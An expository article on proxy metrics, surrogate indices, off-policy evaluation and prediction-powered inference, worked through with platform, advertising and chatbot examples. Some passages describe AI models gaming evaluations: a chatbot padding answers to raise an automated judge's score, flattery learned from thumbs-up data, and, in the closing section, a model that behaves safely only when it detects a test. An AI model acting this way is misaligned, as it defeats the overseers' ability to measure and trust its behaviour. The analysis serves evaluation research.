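| 30% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.27 | +0.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.55 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 | +0.17 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

Up to a budget of 50%, choosing people by clicks works perfectly, because group 1 comes first on both measures. Beyond that, every extra place goes to group 2 and satisfaction falls. At 80%, the platform would do slightly better by choosing people at random. With no budget limit, "random treatment" means treating everyone, which beats the clicks policy by 0.2. The same proxy can therefore work perfectly or do worse than random treatment, depending on how many people the platform treats, so a test at one budget is little guide to how the proxy will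 perform at another.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Xu and colleagues construct three examples in which a proxy passes a check that seems demanding but still leads to the wrong policy. Product teams often defend a proxy by saying it correlates with the outcome they care about.

In the first, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment (A = 1) and half of users have some trait (X = 1), such as being heavy users. Leaving out random noise with variance 1,

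S = A + αX and Y = −A + αX

The treatment raises the proxy S by 1 and lowers the outcome Y by 1 for everyone. Heavy users score α points higher on both, and when α is large this difference is much bigger than the effect of the treatment. The correlation between S and Y is therefore high: it is 0.94 when α is 10 and approaches 1 as α grows. Regret is 1 whatever the correlation, because the policy based on the proxy treats everyone when the best policy is to treat nobody.

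A careful analyst might check the correlation separately among treated and untreated users, so that the treatment itself cannot distort it. The second example is built to pass this check. It has

S = βX + α(1 − A) and Y = βX − α(1 − A)

with X spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correlation between the potential values of proxy and outcome, with or without treatment, is β²/(β² + 12), which is 0.97 when β is 20. But treatment lowers S by α and raises Y by α, so the proxy's policy treats nobody and should have treated everybody. (The first example would also have passed this check, with a correlation of 0.96 when α is 10.) A correlation within one group compares different people under the same treatment, whereas a policy needs to know what changes for the same kind of person under a different one.

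So the analyst might go straight to the effects and require τ_S and τ_Y to have the same sign for every kind of user. Earlier work on targeting assumed this, and it does bring regret to zero if there is no budget. The third example shows what happens when there is one. Let

τ_S = α + βX and τ_Y = α − βX

with α larger than β, so that both effects are positive for everyone. The users whose proxy rises most are the ones whose outcome rises least. With α = 3, β = 2 and a budget of 50%, the proxy's policy treats the half of users with X above 0.5 and gains 0.75. The best policy treats the other half and gains 1.25. Random treatment gains 1.00, so a proxy that never gets a sign wrong does worse than chance.

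An example in the paper's supplement troubles me more than any of these, if only because its proxy looks so well behaved.

| Type of user (a third each) | Proxy without and with treatment | Outcome without and with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| B | 3 → 2 | 3 → 4 |
| C | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |

Among both treated and untreated users, the average outcome is 2 for those with a proxy value of 2 and 3 for those with a proxy value of 3. The proxy also gives the right average effect, since the treatment's average effect is zero on both the proxy and the outcome. But a policy based on the proxy treats type A, whom the treatment harms, and skips type B, whom it helps. The average outcome is 2 under that policy, 8/3 under the best policy and 7/3 under random treatment at any budget. The errors for A and B cancel in the average, so a proxy can be accurate enough to judge a launch and still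 be worse than random choice for deciding who gets the product. Predicting the outcome from both the proxy and each user's type would avoid this mistake.

### Estimating regret from two experiments

The formula for regret contains τ_S and τ_Y separately and never asks how S and Y vary together in one person, which is why two separate experiments are enough. Xu and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

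1. Fit models of the proxy, with and without treatment, on the experiment that recorded the proxy.
2. Fit models of the true outcome on half of the experiment that recorded the outcome.
3. Subtract predictions to estimate both effects for each kind of user, and derive the two policies from them.
4. In the other half of the outcome data, give each user a doubly robust score for the effect on Y, multiply it by π_Y − π_S, and average.

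On the invented platform, the multiplier in the last step is 0 for group 1, −1 for group 2 and +1 for group 3, so the estimate adds the satisfaction that group 2 loses to the satisfaction that group 3 misses. This step uses fresh data for the same reason that honest causal forests do.

The doubly robust score tolerates errors in the outcome models but not in the policies. A policy switches from 0 to 1 when the estimated effect crosses zero. If a group's true effect on clicks is +0.01 and the estimate is −0.01, this small error of 0.02 reverses the decision for the whole group.

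Mistakes of this kind in the satisfaction policy have little effect on the regret estimate, because they happen only where the choice of feed barely changes satisfaction. In the clicks policy they happen where the choice of feed barely changes clicks, but it may still change satisfaction a lot. Suppose estimates are off by at most 0.1 and 5% of users lie within 0.1 of each policy's threshold. Errors in the satisfaction policy can then shift the regret estimate by at most 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the feed changes satisfaction by 2 points among users near the clicks threshold, errors in the clicks policy can shift the estimate by up to 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

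Xu and colleagues control this with margin conditions, which limit how many users can be close to a threshold. For clicks, the condition is that the share of users with an effect between −*t* and *t* shrinks at least as fast as some power of *t*:

P(|τ_S(X)| ≤ t) ≤ C × t^α, with α above 0

This condition rules out a large group of users whose effects exactly equal the threshold, such as a large group on whom the treatment has no effect. Under a budget, the threshold is the effect of the last user who gets a place, instead of zero. The invented platform satisfies the condition without a budget, because no group's effect is near zero. It fails the condition with a budget of 70%, because the last user who gets a place is in group 2, where everyone has the same effect of +3.

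To justify a confidence interval based on the usual normal approximation, the paper also requires the largest error in τ_S, raised to the power α, to shrink faster than 1/√n, where *n* is the number of users in the final step. If effects on clicks are spread smoothly through zero, α is 1, and the estimates of those effects would have to be more accurate than even a simple, correctly specified regression on a similar number of users can generally produce. The guarantee therefore covers cases in which users thin out near the threshold, and many real populations may not fit this pattern.

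A platform can avoid the difficulty by comparing two policies fixed in advance, such as the one it deployed and a named alternative. Because neither policy changes with the data, the difference in their outcomes is an ordinary average, and no margin condition is needed. This gives the loss relative to that alternative, which may be smaller than the loss relative to the best policy.

In simulations with 500 to 3,000 users, Xu and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time over 10,000 repetitions. But the intervals were wide. The simulation formulas imply a true regret of roughly 0.01, or one percentage point in the chance of a good outcome, while the estimate's standard deviation was 0.055 with 500 users and 0.021 with 3,000. A bias as large as the regret itself would therefore barely affect how often the intervals contain the true value, so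 the simulations are a weak test of the threshold problem.

### Regret in advertising data

Xu and colleagues also used real data from Criteo, an online advertising company. Criteo had pooled several experiments in which it randomly withheld an advertiser's ads from some users and recorded what all users did over two weeks. The true outcome is whether the user bought something on the advertiser's site (conversion). The two proxies are whether the user visited the site and whether the user saw an ad (exposure). The researchers estimated effects with four machine-learning methods and set budgets of 5% to 20% of users.

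Regret was between 5 and 20 purchases per 100,000 users, and nearly every confidence interval excluded zero. Choosing users by either proxy brought in 27 to 56 more purchases per 100,000 than choosing them at random. Xu and colleagues conclude that regret is small and that the proxies' policies closely match the best ones.

That conclusion rests on absolute numbers, and purchases are so rare that any policy would have a small absolute regret. Dividing regret by the gain of the purchase-trained policy gives a different impression. The table shows this ratio for visits.

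| Method | Budget | Gain per 100,000 | Regret per 100,000 | Share of attainable gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5% | 42 | 20 | 32% |
| LightGBM | 5% | 50 | 16 | 24% |
| XGBoost | 5% | 30 | 14 | 32% |
| Gradient boosting | 5% | 46 | 15 | 25% |
| Random forest | 20% | 65 | 9 | 13% |
| LightGBM | 20% | 73 | 6 | 7% |
| XGBoost | 20% | 47 | 5 | 10% |
| Gradient boosting | 20% | 52 | 9 | 15% |

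An advertiser who can reach only 5% of users and picks them by predicted visits loses between a quarter and a third of the extra purchases it could have gained. At 20%, the loss is around a tenth. Regret grew with the budget on the invented platform, but here it mostly shrinks, probably because a larger budget can reach most of the persuadable buyers even if the ranking is imperfect.

The "attainable" gain is only the gain of the policy that the same method learned from purchases. At 5%, XGBoost's purchase-trained policy gained 44 per 100,000, less than the 50 gained by LightGBM's visit-trained policy. XGBoost's visit-trained policy has a regret of 14 against XGBoost's purchase-trained policy, but 36 against LightGBM's. An advertiser using XGBoost trained on visits would therefore have gained more by switching to LightGBM than by training on purchases.

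The data also has a problem. The paper's dataset has 25,309,483 rows, exactly the size of Criteo's first release. Criteo AI Lab warns in an erratum on its *Criteo Uplift Prediction Dataset* (2018) page that this release has a leak, because a model can artificially improve its uplift predictions by inferring which advertiser a user belongs to. Diemert, Betlei and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Individual Treatment Effect Prediction and Uplift Modeling*, explain that the pooled experiments treated different shares of their users. If one advertiser showed ads to 95% of its users and had many buyers, while another showed them to 70% and had few, a pooled comparison would attribute part of the difference between the advertisers to the ads. Criteo withdrew the first release and issued a corrected one with 13,979,592 rows, in which every experiment has the same treated share.

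The correction changed the relationship that regret depends on. According to *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021), Criteo originally reported that ads raised visits by 68.7% and purchases by 37.2%, but in the corrected data they raise visits by 27.0% and purchases by 59.4%. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) gives similar figures for a tenth of the corrected data, with purchase rates of 0.31% among treated users and 0.20% among the rest. Xu and colleagues modelled each user's chance of treatment, which may have removed some of the bias, but their regret figures are best read as a demonstration of the method until somebody repeats the analysis on the corrected data.

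Even then, the result would not carry over to Criteo's business or to most other proxies. Criteo sampled the records unevenly so that nobody could infer how effective its ads are. The proxies are also linked unusually closely to the outcome, since nobody can buy without visiting the site, whereas clicks and satisfaction have no such built-in link. Users in the control group never see the ads, so the effect of treatment on exposure is just the chance that a treated user sees one. That chance cannot be negative, so an advertiser could never use exposure to identify people whom ads put off.

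The definition of regret assumes that the analyst knows the best policy, but training on the true outcome does not always find it. Diemert and colleagues advise modelling visits instead of purchases on this dataset, because purchases are so rare that the signal is too weak. A policy trained on visits may well bring in more purchases than one trained on purchases.

### Systems with many actions

So far, each user has either received the treatment or not. But a ranking system chooses among many possible orderings of posts, and a chatbot among a practically unlimited number of answers. Regret is still the average outcome under one policy minus the average outcome under another. With more options, analysts estimate those averages differently, by off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one policy to estimate the results of another.

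Suppose a platform has logged, for each user, the characteristics *x*, the action *a* that the system took, the probability p(a|x) with which it took that action, and the outcome Y. To estimate the average outcome under a new policy π, the analyst weights each record by how much more or less likely π makes the logged action:

V̂(π) = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)

This is inverse propensity weighting. If a coin toss had decided who got the feed on the invented platform, the estimate for the clicks policy would use the users in groups 1 and 2 who got it and the users in group 3 who did not. Each of these users would count twice, to represent a similar user who got the opposite assignment. Li, Yan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Reinforcement Learning for Uplift Modeling* that the method works for any number of actions. They subtract the same kind of estimate for taking no action to get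 an unbiased estimate of the policy's uplift.

The weights depend on the actions, not the outcome, so the analyst can reuse them for any outcome in the log. A platform that tuned its ranking on clicks can evaluate the same ranking on satisfaction or retention without running a new experiment. If the log comes from the deployed policy, the average outcome under that policy is the average in the log, and only the alternatives need weights. The loss is the difference in average outcome between the best alternative and the deployed policy. An analyst who searches the log for that alternative should evaluate it on records not used in the search.

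The overlap assumption applies here too, so the logging system must have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Even then, the estimate can be very noisy. Suppose the system picked one of ten layouts at random for each of 10,000 users, and the new policy picks one particular layout for each user. About 1,000 records match, and each counts ten times. Even if satisfaction is exactly 50 for every user under every layout, the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, because the number of matching records varies by chance. If 1,030 records match, for example, the estimate is 51.5.

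Li and colleagues therefore recommend a self-normalised version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. In this example it gives exactly 50 every time. It has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Adding a model of the outcome, as the doubly robust score does, also reduces the noise. Neither method increases the number of matching records, which can be small. If a page has five slots and the system fills each at random from ten posts, the new policy's page matches about one record in 100,000.

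Comparing two policies is easier when they mostly agree, because records on which they agree cancel out of the difference, as group 1 did in the regret calculation. Two versions of a chatbot seldom agree that closely. The developer knows the probability of every answer under both versions, but the weight for an answer is the product of the probability ratios for all its words. If the new version makes each of 200 words 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and a single record can dominate the estimate. If a test can measure the outcome on demand, the developer can avoid the weights by having the new version write fresh answers and testing those.

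## What if the true outcome is known for only some cases, or arrives late?

Facebook needed two years to learn that leaving quality terms out of its ranking made people less active, and few product teams will wait that long to decide on a launch. Other outcomes can be measured in time, but only for a few cases, because surveys and human raters cost money. In both situations, an analyst can estimate the effect on the missing outcome from the proxy, which is then called a surrogate. The estimate depends on the link between the proxy and the outcome, and optimising a system for the proxy can break that link.

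### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, work with two datasets. An experiment records the treatment, some early outcomes and people's characteristics, but ends before the late outcome arrives. An older set of records has the early and late outcomes and the same characteristics, but no information about the treatment. The analyst then

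1. uses the older records to predict the late outcome from the early outcomes and the characteristics (this prediction is the surrogate index),
2. computes the prediction for everyone in the experiment, and
3. subtracts the untreated group's average prediction from the treated group's.

Suppose the older records show that 90-day retention is 4 points higher for each extra weekly session on a platform. If a new feed adds half a session a week, the index predicts that retention will rise by 2 points.

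Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s with nine years of follow-up. In Riverside, a randomised trial found that the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside Riverside's late outcomes and learned the index from three other sites. Using the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare receipt, the index predicted a rise of 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming that it would last would have given an estimate that was far too high. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points.

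Besides random assignment, the method needs two conditions. The *surrogacy condition*, which goes back to Prentice (1989), is that once the surrogates and characteristics are known, the treatment carries no further information about the expected outcome:

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

The *stability condition*, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, requires that people with the same surrogate values and characteristics have the same expected outcome in the older records as in the experiment. The older records must also contain every kind of case that occurs in the experiment.

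Athey and colleagues prove that these conditions cannot be tested with the two datasets, because no record contains both the treatment and the late outcome. In Riverside they did have the late outcomes, so they could check whether treatment still predicted employment among people with the same surrogates. Treatment did predict it when the surrogates covered three calendar quarters or fewer. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched measured long-term effects, so that later job-training studies can use them. Their own test was fairly easy, since all four sites ran versions of the same programme.

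### How a surrogate can point the wrong way

Suppose the new feed also wears people out in a way that session counts don't show, so retention falls by 3 points among users with the same number of sessions. The true effect is 2 − 3 = −1, but the index still predicts +2.

Learning the index from the current experiment hardly helps if the prediction leaves out the treatment. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, shows that in a linear model the index then errs by

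−δ × σ² / (σ² + γ²p(1 − p))

where δ is the effect that bypasses the surrogate, γ is the effect on the surrogate, σ² is the surrogate's remaining variance among similar users with the same treatment, and *p* is the treated share. If σ is 2 sessions and a coin toss decides who gets the feed, the index predicts +1.95 instead of +2.

This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* as a case where the treatment is associated with a higher surrogate value, and a higher surrogate value is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

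The paradox can also occur when the whole effect passes through the surrogate. The following example adapts one of Chen's. Let U be a user's enthusiasm, and let the new feed (T = 1) add one session for everyone:

S = U + T and Y = 2U − S/2

Each session lowers satisfaction by half a point, but enthusiasts have more sessions and are more satisfied anyway. In the older records nobody has the new feed, so S = U and satisfaction equals 1.5 × S. The index therefore predicts that the feed will raise satisfaction by 1.5, when it actually lowers it by 0.5. Randomising the feed does not prevent this error, because it does not randomise enthusiasm among people with the same number of sessions. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) therefore requires that the surrogate and the outcome share no unmeasured cause, and that the treatment affects the outcome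 only through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such causes can make a change that raises engagement but drives users away look good for retention.

The paradox can arise from averaging even if no session harms anyone. Suppose the feed adds two sessions per user for three quarters of users, who get nothing from them, and removes one session per user for the rest, who gain 2 points of satisfaction from each session. The average user then has 1.25 more sessions but is 0.5 points less satisfied. If the platform has recorded each user's group, it can easily correct for this by using a different slope for each group in the index.

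Adding surrogates can also help. In an example from Athey and colleagues, past adverts were informative, so clicks on them predicted purchases. A new clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone overpredicts sales. Measuring time spent on the seller's website as well would reveal much of the difference between the two kinds of advert. But adding surrogates never guarantees that they capture the whole effect. An analyst who doubts that they do can set a limit on the effect that bypasses them. If that effect is at most 3 points in either direction, an index estimate of +2 means the true effect is between about −1 and +5.

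Medical regulators have had to act on such doubtful evidence. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque, although two late-stage trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

### Correcting predictions with a random sample

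Outcomes often arrive for some users before others. Chen describes a retailer that enrols customers in an email experiment over four weeks and counts purchases in the two weeks after each email. At a review in week 2.8, the purchase count is complete for two sevenths of the customers enrolled so far, while data on website visits are available for all of them.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the known outcomes to correct the predictions. The version called PPI++ is

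τ̂ = τ̂(Y, labelled) + λ × [τ̂(Ŷ, all) − τ̂(Ŷ, labelled)]

where "labelled" users are those whose outcome is known, Ŷ is the predicted outcome, and each τ̂ is a treated average minus an untreated average.

In the example where the new feed lowers retention by 1 point while the index predicts +2, suppose the platform knows the retention of only a random fifth of users, and the measured effect among them is −1.6. The predicted effect is +2.0 among all users but +1.5 among the labelled ones, so by chance the labelled sample makes the new feed look half a point worse than the full sample would. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is −1.6 + 0.5 = −1.1.

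The prediction's wrong sign does no harm because the formula uses only the difference between two predicted effects. If the labelled users are a random sample, that difference averages to zero for any fixed prediction rule, however inaccurate. PPI++ therefore doesn't require the surrogacy condition. An analyst who trains the rule on the same labelled outcomes has to split the sample, as with the doubly robust score. Chen notes that the correction has the same structure as a survey-sampling estimator from the 1970s.

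The weight λ limits the damage from a useless prediction. When the two groups are equally large and equally variable, the best weight is the slope from regressing actual outcomes on predicted ones, which is close to zero if the predictions are uninformative. With that weight, the variance of the labelled-only estimate shrinks by the factor

1 − r²(1 − π)

where *r* is the correlation between actual and predicted outcomes within each group and π is the labelled share. At a correlation of 0.8 with a fifth of users labelled, the variance roughly halves. At 0.2, the figure that one platform gave Cunningham and colleagues' workshop for its predicted survey answers, it falls by 3%.

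That gain is modest compared with the surrogate index's when its conditions hold. In Chen's simulations with a valid surrogate and 5% to 20% of outcomes known, the index cut the typical error by a factor of 2.9 to 5.5, while PPI++ cut it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. To get some of the larger gain safely, Liu and colleagues compute a benchmark that does not assume surrogacy and several estimates that do, each with different surrogates. They then pick the estimate that seems to have the smallest error, counting both bias and noise. In large samples, this should do about as well as the benchmark or better. But they judge an estimate's bias by its distance from the benchmark, which is itself noisy when few outcomes are known.

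Instead of an assumption about behaviour, PPI++ relies on the assumption that the labelled cases represent the rest, which can also be wrong. The retailer's labelled customers are the earliest to enrol, so they don't represent the others if keen customers enrol first or if the email loses its novelty after a week. A company that pays for its labels can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which cases to label.

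A different problem arises when some people have no outcome to measure. Only buyers can be satisfied with a purchase, and an advert changes who buys, so comparing buyers' satisfaction with and without the advert compares different kinds of people. Chen advises choosing an outcome that every user has, such as revenue per user, with zeros for those who bought nothing.

### Automated judges

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers because human grades are expensive. The automated grade is a surrogate for the human one, and the same correction applies. Suppose two versions of a chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. An automated judge grades every pair of answers, and people grade a random 500 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new version leads by 0.30 in the judge's grades over all prompts and by 0.28 over the 500, but it trails by 0.02 in the human grades. With λ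 = 0.5, the estimate is −0.02 + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.28) = −0.01. The judge may score longer answers higher, but almost all of that bias cancels in the subtraction.

The variance formula also shows how much human grading the judge saves. If the judge's grades correlate with people's at 0.7, the 500 human grades are as informative as about 935 would be without the judge. At a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 520, so the judge replaces 20 human grades. These correlations must be calculated on the *differences* in grades between the two versions, because a judge can agree closely with people about which prompts get good answers and still be poor at telling two versions apart.

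The estimate can't be better than the labels, though. If people also prefer longer answers when they are no more useful, the correction will reproduce that preference. OpenAI's thumbs-up data came from real users and may still have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery. A developer who cares whether a user's problem stays solved should spend the labelling budget on asking a random sample of users a week later, even if this yields far fewer labels than a rating page would.

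Reusing labels to choose between versions also introduces error. If a developer compares 50 versions on the same 500 prompts and keeps the one with the best corrected score, that score will be too high on average, for the same reason that the best of 100 answers looked better than it was. Labelling a new random sample for the chosen version removes this error.

### Choosing which outcomes to measure

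A simple random sample is safe but can waste measurements. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study a system that acts, sees the surrogate, and then decides whether to measure the true outcome. They argue that a measurement is more useful when the policies being compared would have acted differently in that case, and when the surrogate leaves the outcome uncertain. If both policies would show a user the same feed, her survey answer can't help to choose between them.

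To keep the estimate unbiased, they correct for the unequal chances of measurement. If ρ is the probability of measuring a case, *h* is the predicted outcome, and Q is 1 for measured cases and 0 for others, each case counts as

h + (Q/ρ) × (Y − h)

As in the doubly robust score, the correction divides each measured case's prediction error by the chance that the case would be measured. If that chance was 5%, the error is multiplied by 20.

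Suppose the automated judge's typical error is 0.1 on half of the answers and 0.5 on the other half. With enough money to check 10% of all answers, the best plan checks 3.3% of the first half and 16.7% of the second. This lowers the part of the variance that depends on the plan by 31% compared with checking 10% of each half.

Seeing the surrogate first can matter much more than that. In a deliberately extreme example, Lee and Kosorok consider two actions whose outcomes differ in only a small share of cases, and a surrogate that identifies those cases but not the better action. Suppose the share is 1% of 10,000 cases, the budget is 50 measurements, and the outcome runs from 0 to 1 per case. A developer who must choose what to measure before seeing the surrogate can expect to lose at least 25 points in total in the less favourable of the two possible situations. One who waits for the first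 informative case and measures it can expect to lose about half a point. Real surrogates help less, and on data from the video app behind the KuaiRec benchmark, the advantage over a rule that ignored the surrogate grew and then shrank as the budget increased.

Checking fewer answers where the judge seems reliable can miss new faults when a system is being optimised. The developer learned where the judge errs from earlier answers, and new faults may appear where it used to be reliable. Lee and Kosorok set a minimum probability of measurement for every case that bears on the choice of policy. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but if the minimum is very low, each fault found in a rarely checked group gets a very large weight and the estimate becomes erratic.

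### Learning a proxy from past experiments

Companies that run many A/B tests have another source of evidence. For each past test they know the effect on the proxy and the effect on the main metric, which they often call the north star, such as retention. Because each test was randomised, both numbers are causal effects, so a regression across tests avoids the trap of enthusiasts who have more sessions and are also happier. Suppose three tests changed sessions by +2, +1 and −1 and retention by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1. The best-fitting weight is

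(2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1) / (2² + 1² + 1²) = 0.2

so a new test that adds 3 sessions should add about 0.6 points of retention. With several proxies, the same regression gives each a weight, and their weighted sum is a *composite proxy*.

One trial is not enough to validate a proxy. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025), Margueritte and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions, any early measure that a treatment moves can be multiplied by a constant so that the treatment's average effect on it equals the average effect on the outcome. They propose judging a surrogate index over several trials, by checking whether trials with larger effects on the index also have larger effects on the outcome.

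Netflix has used such a proxy. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), its analysts built a linear combination of metrics, compared it with the previous decision metric on 123 past tests, and adopted it after it did better. They had since computed it for 257 tests.

A proxy must also be sensitive enough for an ordinary test to detect a change in it. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive proxies tended to be worse at tracking the long-term metric. Its method looks for combinations of metrics that no other combination beats on both sensitivity and tracking, and leaves the company to choose among them. A company that wants quick answers will be drawn to the most sensitive combinations, which track the long-term metric least well.

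Sometimes the main metric is available at the end of the test but is too noisy to settle the matter. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, averages the two estimated effects and launches a change if the average is significantly above zero. For reasonably large tests, the weights that give the best expected result for the main metric are nearly proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

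Here Σ describes how true effects vary and move together across past tests, Ω is the sampling noise per user, *n* is the number of users in each group, and *z* is the significance threshold. Γ lists how closely each metric's true effect moves with the true effect on the main metric. As *n* grows, the noise term approaches zero and the weight shifts to the main metric, which gets all of it in the limit. With the settings from Chou's simulation, where the true effects correlate at 0.8, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight at 1,000 users per group, 37% at 5,000 and 11% at 20,000.

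Chou also shows why a large test doesn't prevent mistaken launches if the company looks only at the proxy. Of the changes with no true effect on the main metric, a company that decides by that metric would launch 5%, as intended. Under the same settings, a company that decides by the proxy alone would launch about 28% with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000. This is because such changes usually still affect the proxy, about half the time positively, and a larger test detects more of these effects.

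In a Netflix programme of 15 tests, the proxy was clicks and the main metric was plays. At the median test size of about 5 million users per group, the best blend of the two gave clicks 52% of the weight. At 25 million it gave them about 10%, and below 2 million it used clicks alone. The blend had the highest expected return at every size, although Chou calculated those returns from a fitted model rather than measuring them. Plays are also a form of engagement, so a change that raised plays but lowered satisfaction would still pass the test.

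### When optimisation changes the relation

All the methods that rely on a past relation between a proxy and the true outcome can fail for the same reason. After a platform learns the relation, it tunes its system to raise the proxy, and the relation may then no longer hold, depending on how the tuning raises the proxy.

If the system only selects answers by their score, a given score still predicts the same true outcome as before. In the earlier example with normal errors, an index fitted before selection would halve every score, and this would still be right for the best of 100 answers.

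Selection can still lead the system to answers unlike any in the records. In the example with rare large errors, a few hundred past answers may include none of the overrated ones, and an index fitted to those answers would treat a score of 21 as accurate. This failure can at least be detected, because the records contain no score near 21 and so don't meet the requirement of Athey and colleagues that every kind of case in the experiment also occurs in the older data.

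Tuning that changes what produces the scores is more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot learns to pad its answers, which adds 1 to every score without making the answers more valuable. The index converts the extra point into a gain of 0.5, although the true gain is zero. Most of the scores are within the familiar range, so they don't reveal the problem.

Methods for moving a surrogate to a new population don't address changes in what the surrogate means. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, measure how much of the variation in individual treatment effects a surrogate can explain. Nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so they take the worst case over a range of possible relationships between the two outcomes. If the data are compatible with the surrogate rising in people the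 treatment harms, the measure shrinks towards zero. They can recalculate it for a population with a different mix of characteristics, but they assume that people with the same characteristics would respond in the same way. That assumption is sensible when a feed expands to older users, but poor when tuning has changed what a click means.

The weights in a composite proxy depend on the mix of ideas that the company tested in the past. Once teams win launches by raising the proxy, they have a reason to propose changes that raise it easily, and the old weights will overstate the value of those changes. Chou assumes in his model that new tests resemble old ones. His blend offers some protection in large tests, where it relies heavily on current data on the main metric, but none in the Netflix tests small enough to run on clicks alone. The company will find out that the weights are outdated only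 if it keeps measuring the main metric and refits them.

PPI++ does detect this if the labels come from the tuned system. In the padding example, people's grades of the new answers show no gain, so the correction removes the judge's extra point. A gap between the PPI++ estimate and the surrogate index also suggests that the old relation no longer holds, though Chen finds that harmful violations can be too small to detect this way.

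The source of the labels can matter more than their number. In the example with rare large errors, 500 labels from before the tuning have a 61% chance of including no overrated answer. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers chooses an overrated one more than half the time, so ten new labels on its picks would almost certainly include several.

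## What can be said about an outcome that was never measured?

A few new labels for the true outcome can expose a faulty proxy, but if nobody has ever recorded that outcome, no amount of data on the proxy can show whether a system helps or harms people.

Suppose a company tests a new version of a tutoring chatbot. A coin toss decides which version each pupil uses, and the company records the pupil's age, the version and whether the pupil gave the session a thumbs-up. Approval is 50% for the old version and 70% for the new one. The company also wants to know how many pupils can solve a similar problem unaided a month later, but it never tests them. Two different situations would fit the data it has.

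| | Old version (both worlds) | New version, if it teaches | New version, if it flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who approve | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Later success among those who approve | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Later success among the others | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Later success among all pupils | 40% | 48% | 34% |

The new version raises later success by 8 points in the teaching world. It lowers later success by 6 points in the flattering world, because pupils there now approve of sessions that taught them little. If the same figures hold at every age, the company's records are identical in both worlds.

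The reason is that the probability of a complete record is a product:

P(X, T, S, Y) = P(X, T, S) × P(Y | X, T, S)

The company's data can only be used to estimate P(X, T, S), and the two worlds differ only in P(Y | X, T, S). Enrolling a million more pupils would measure the 70% more precisely but would not help tell the two worlds apart. A full set of later test results for the old version would not help either, because the old version has the same figures in both worlds. The surrogacy condition would rule out the flattering world, but only by assuming that a thumbs-up means the same thing under both versions.

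### Behavioural tests of language models

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that tests of whether a language model is aligned face a limit of this kind. An aligned model is defined as one that follows the intended norms everywhere, not only under test. The theorem assumes that evaluators see the model's behaviour in a finite set of situations, that models may react to signs of a test, and that two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to those situations can tell the two models apart.

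Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to get past deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails line the bridge, but in actual use they are there only half the time. An agent that always avoids the lava and an agent that takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing would get the same test results.

The theorem is correct but proves less than it may seem to. It assumes that the two models exist and behave identically under test, and the proof is simply that identical behaviour produces identical data. The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator tested on a thousand sums. The theorem does not show how likely the bad model is, and Santos-Grueiro describes it as "not intended as a universal impossibility result".

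The gap is also easier to close than the tutoring company's. A few layouts without guardrails would be enough to tell the two agents apart, though more layouts with guardrails would not help. The tutoring company could not infer later success from a thumbs-up, whichever pupils it chose.

A corollary in the same paper limits how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. The frequency of any behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information, in nats, that a model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. If *I* is 0.01, which corresponds to a model that can guess which setting it is in correctly about 57% of the time, the limit is 14 percentage points. A model that never gave dangerous advice in tests could still give it in up to 14% of real conversations. To lower that limit to one conversation in a thousand, *I* would have to be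 0.0000005.

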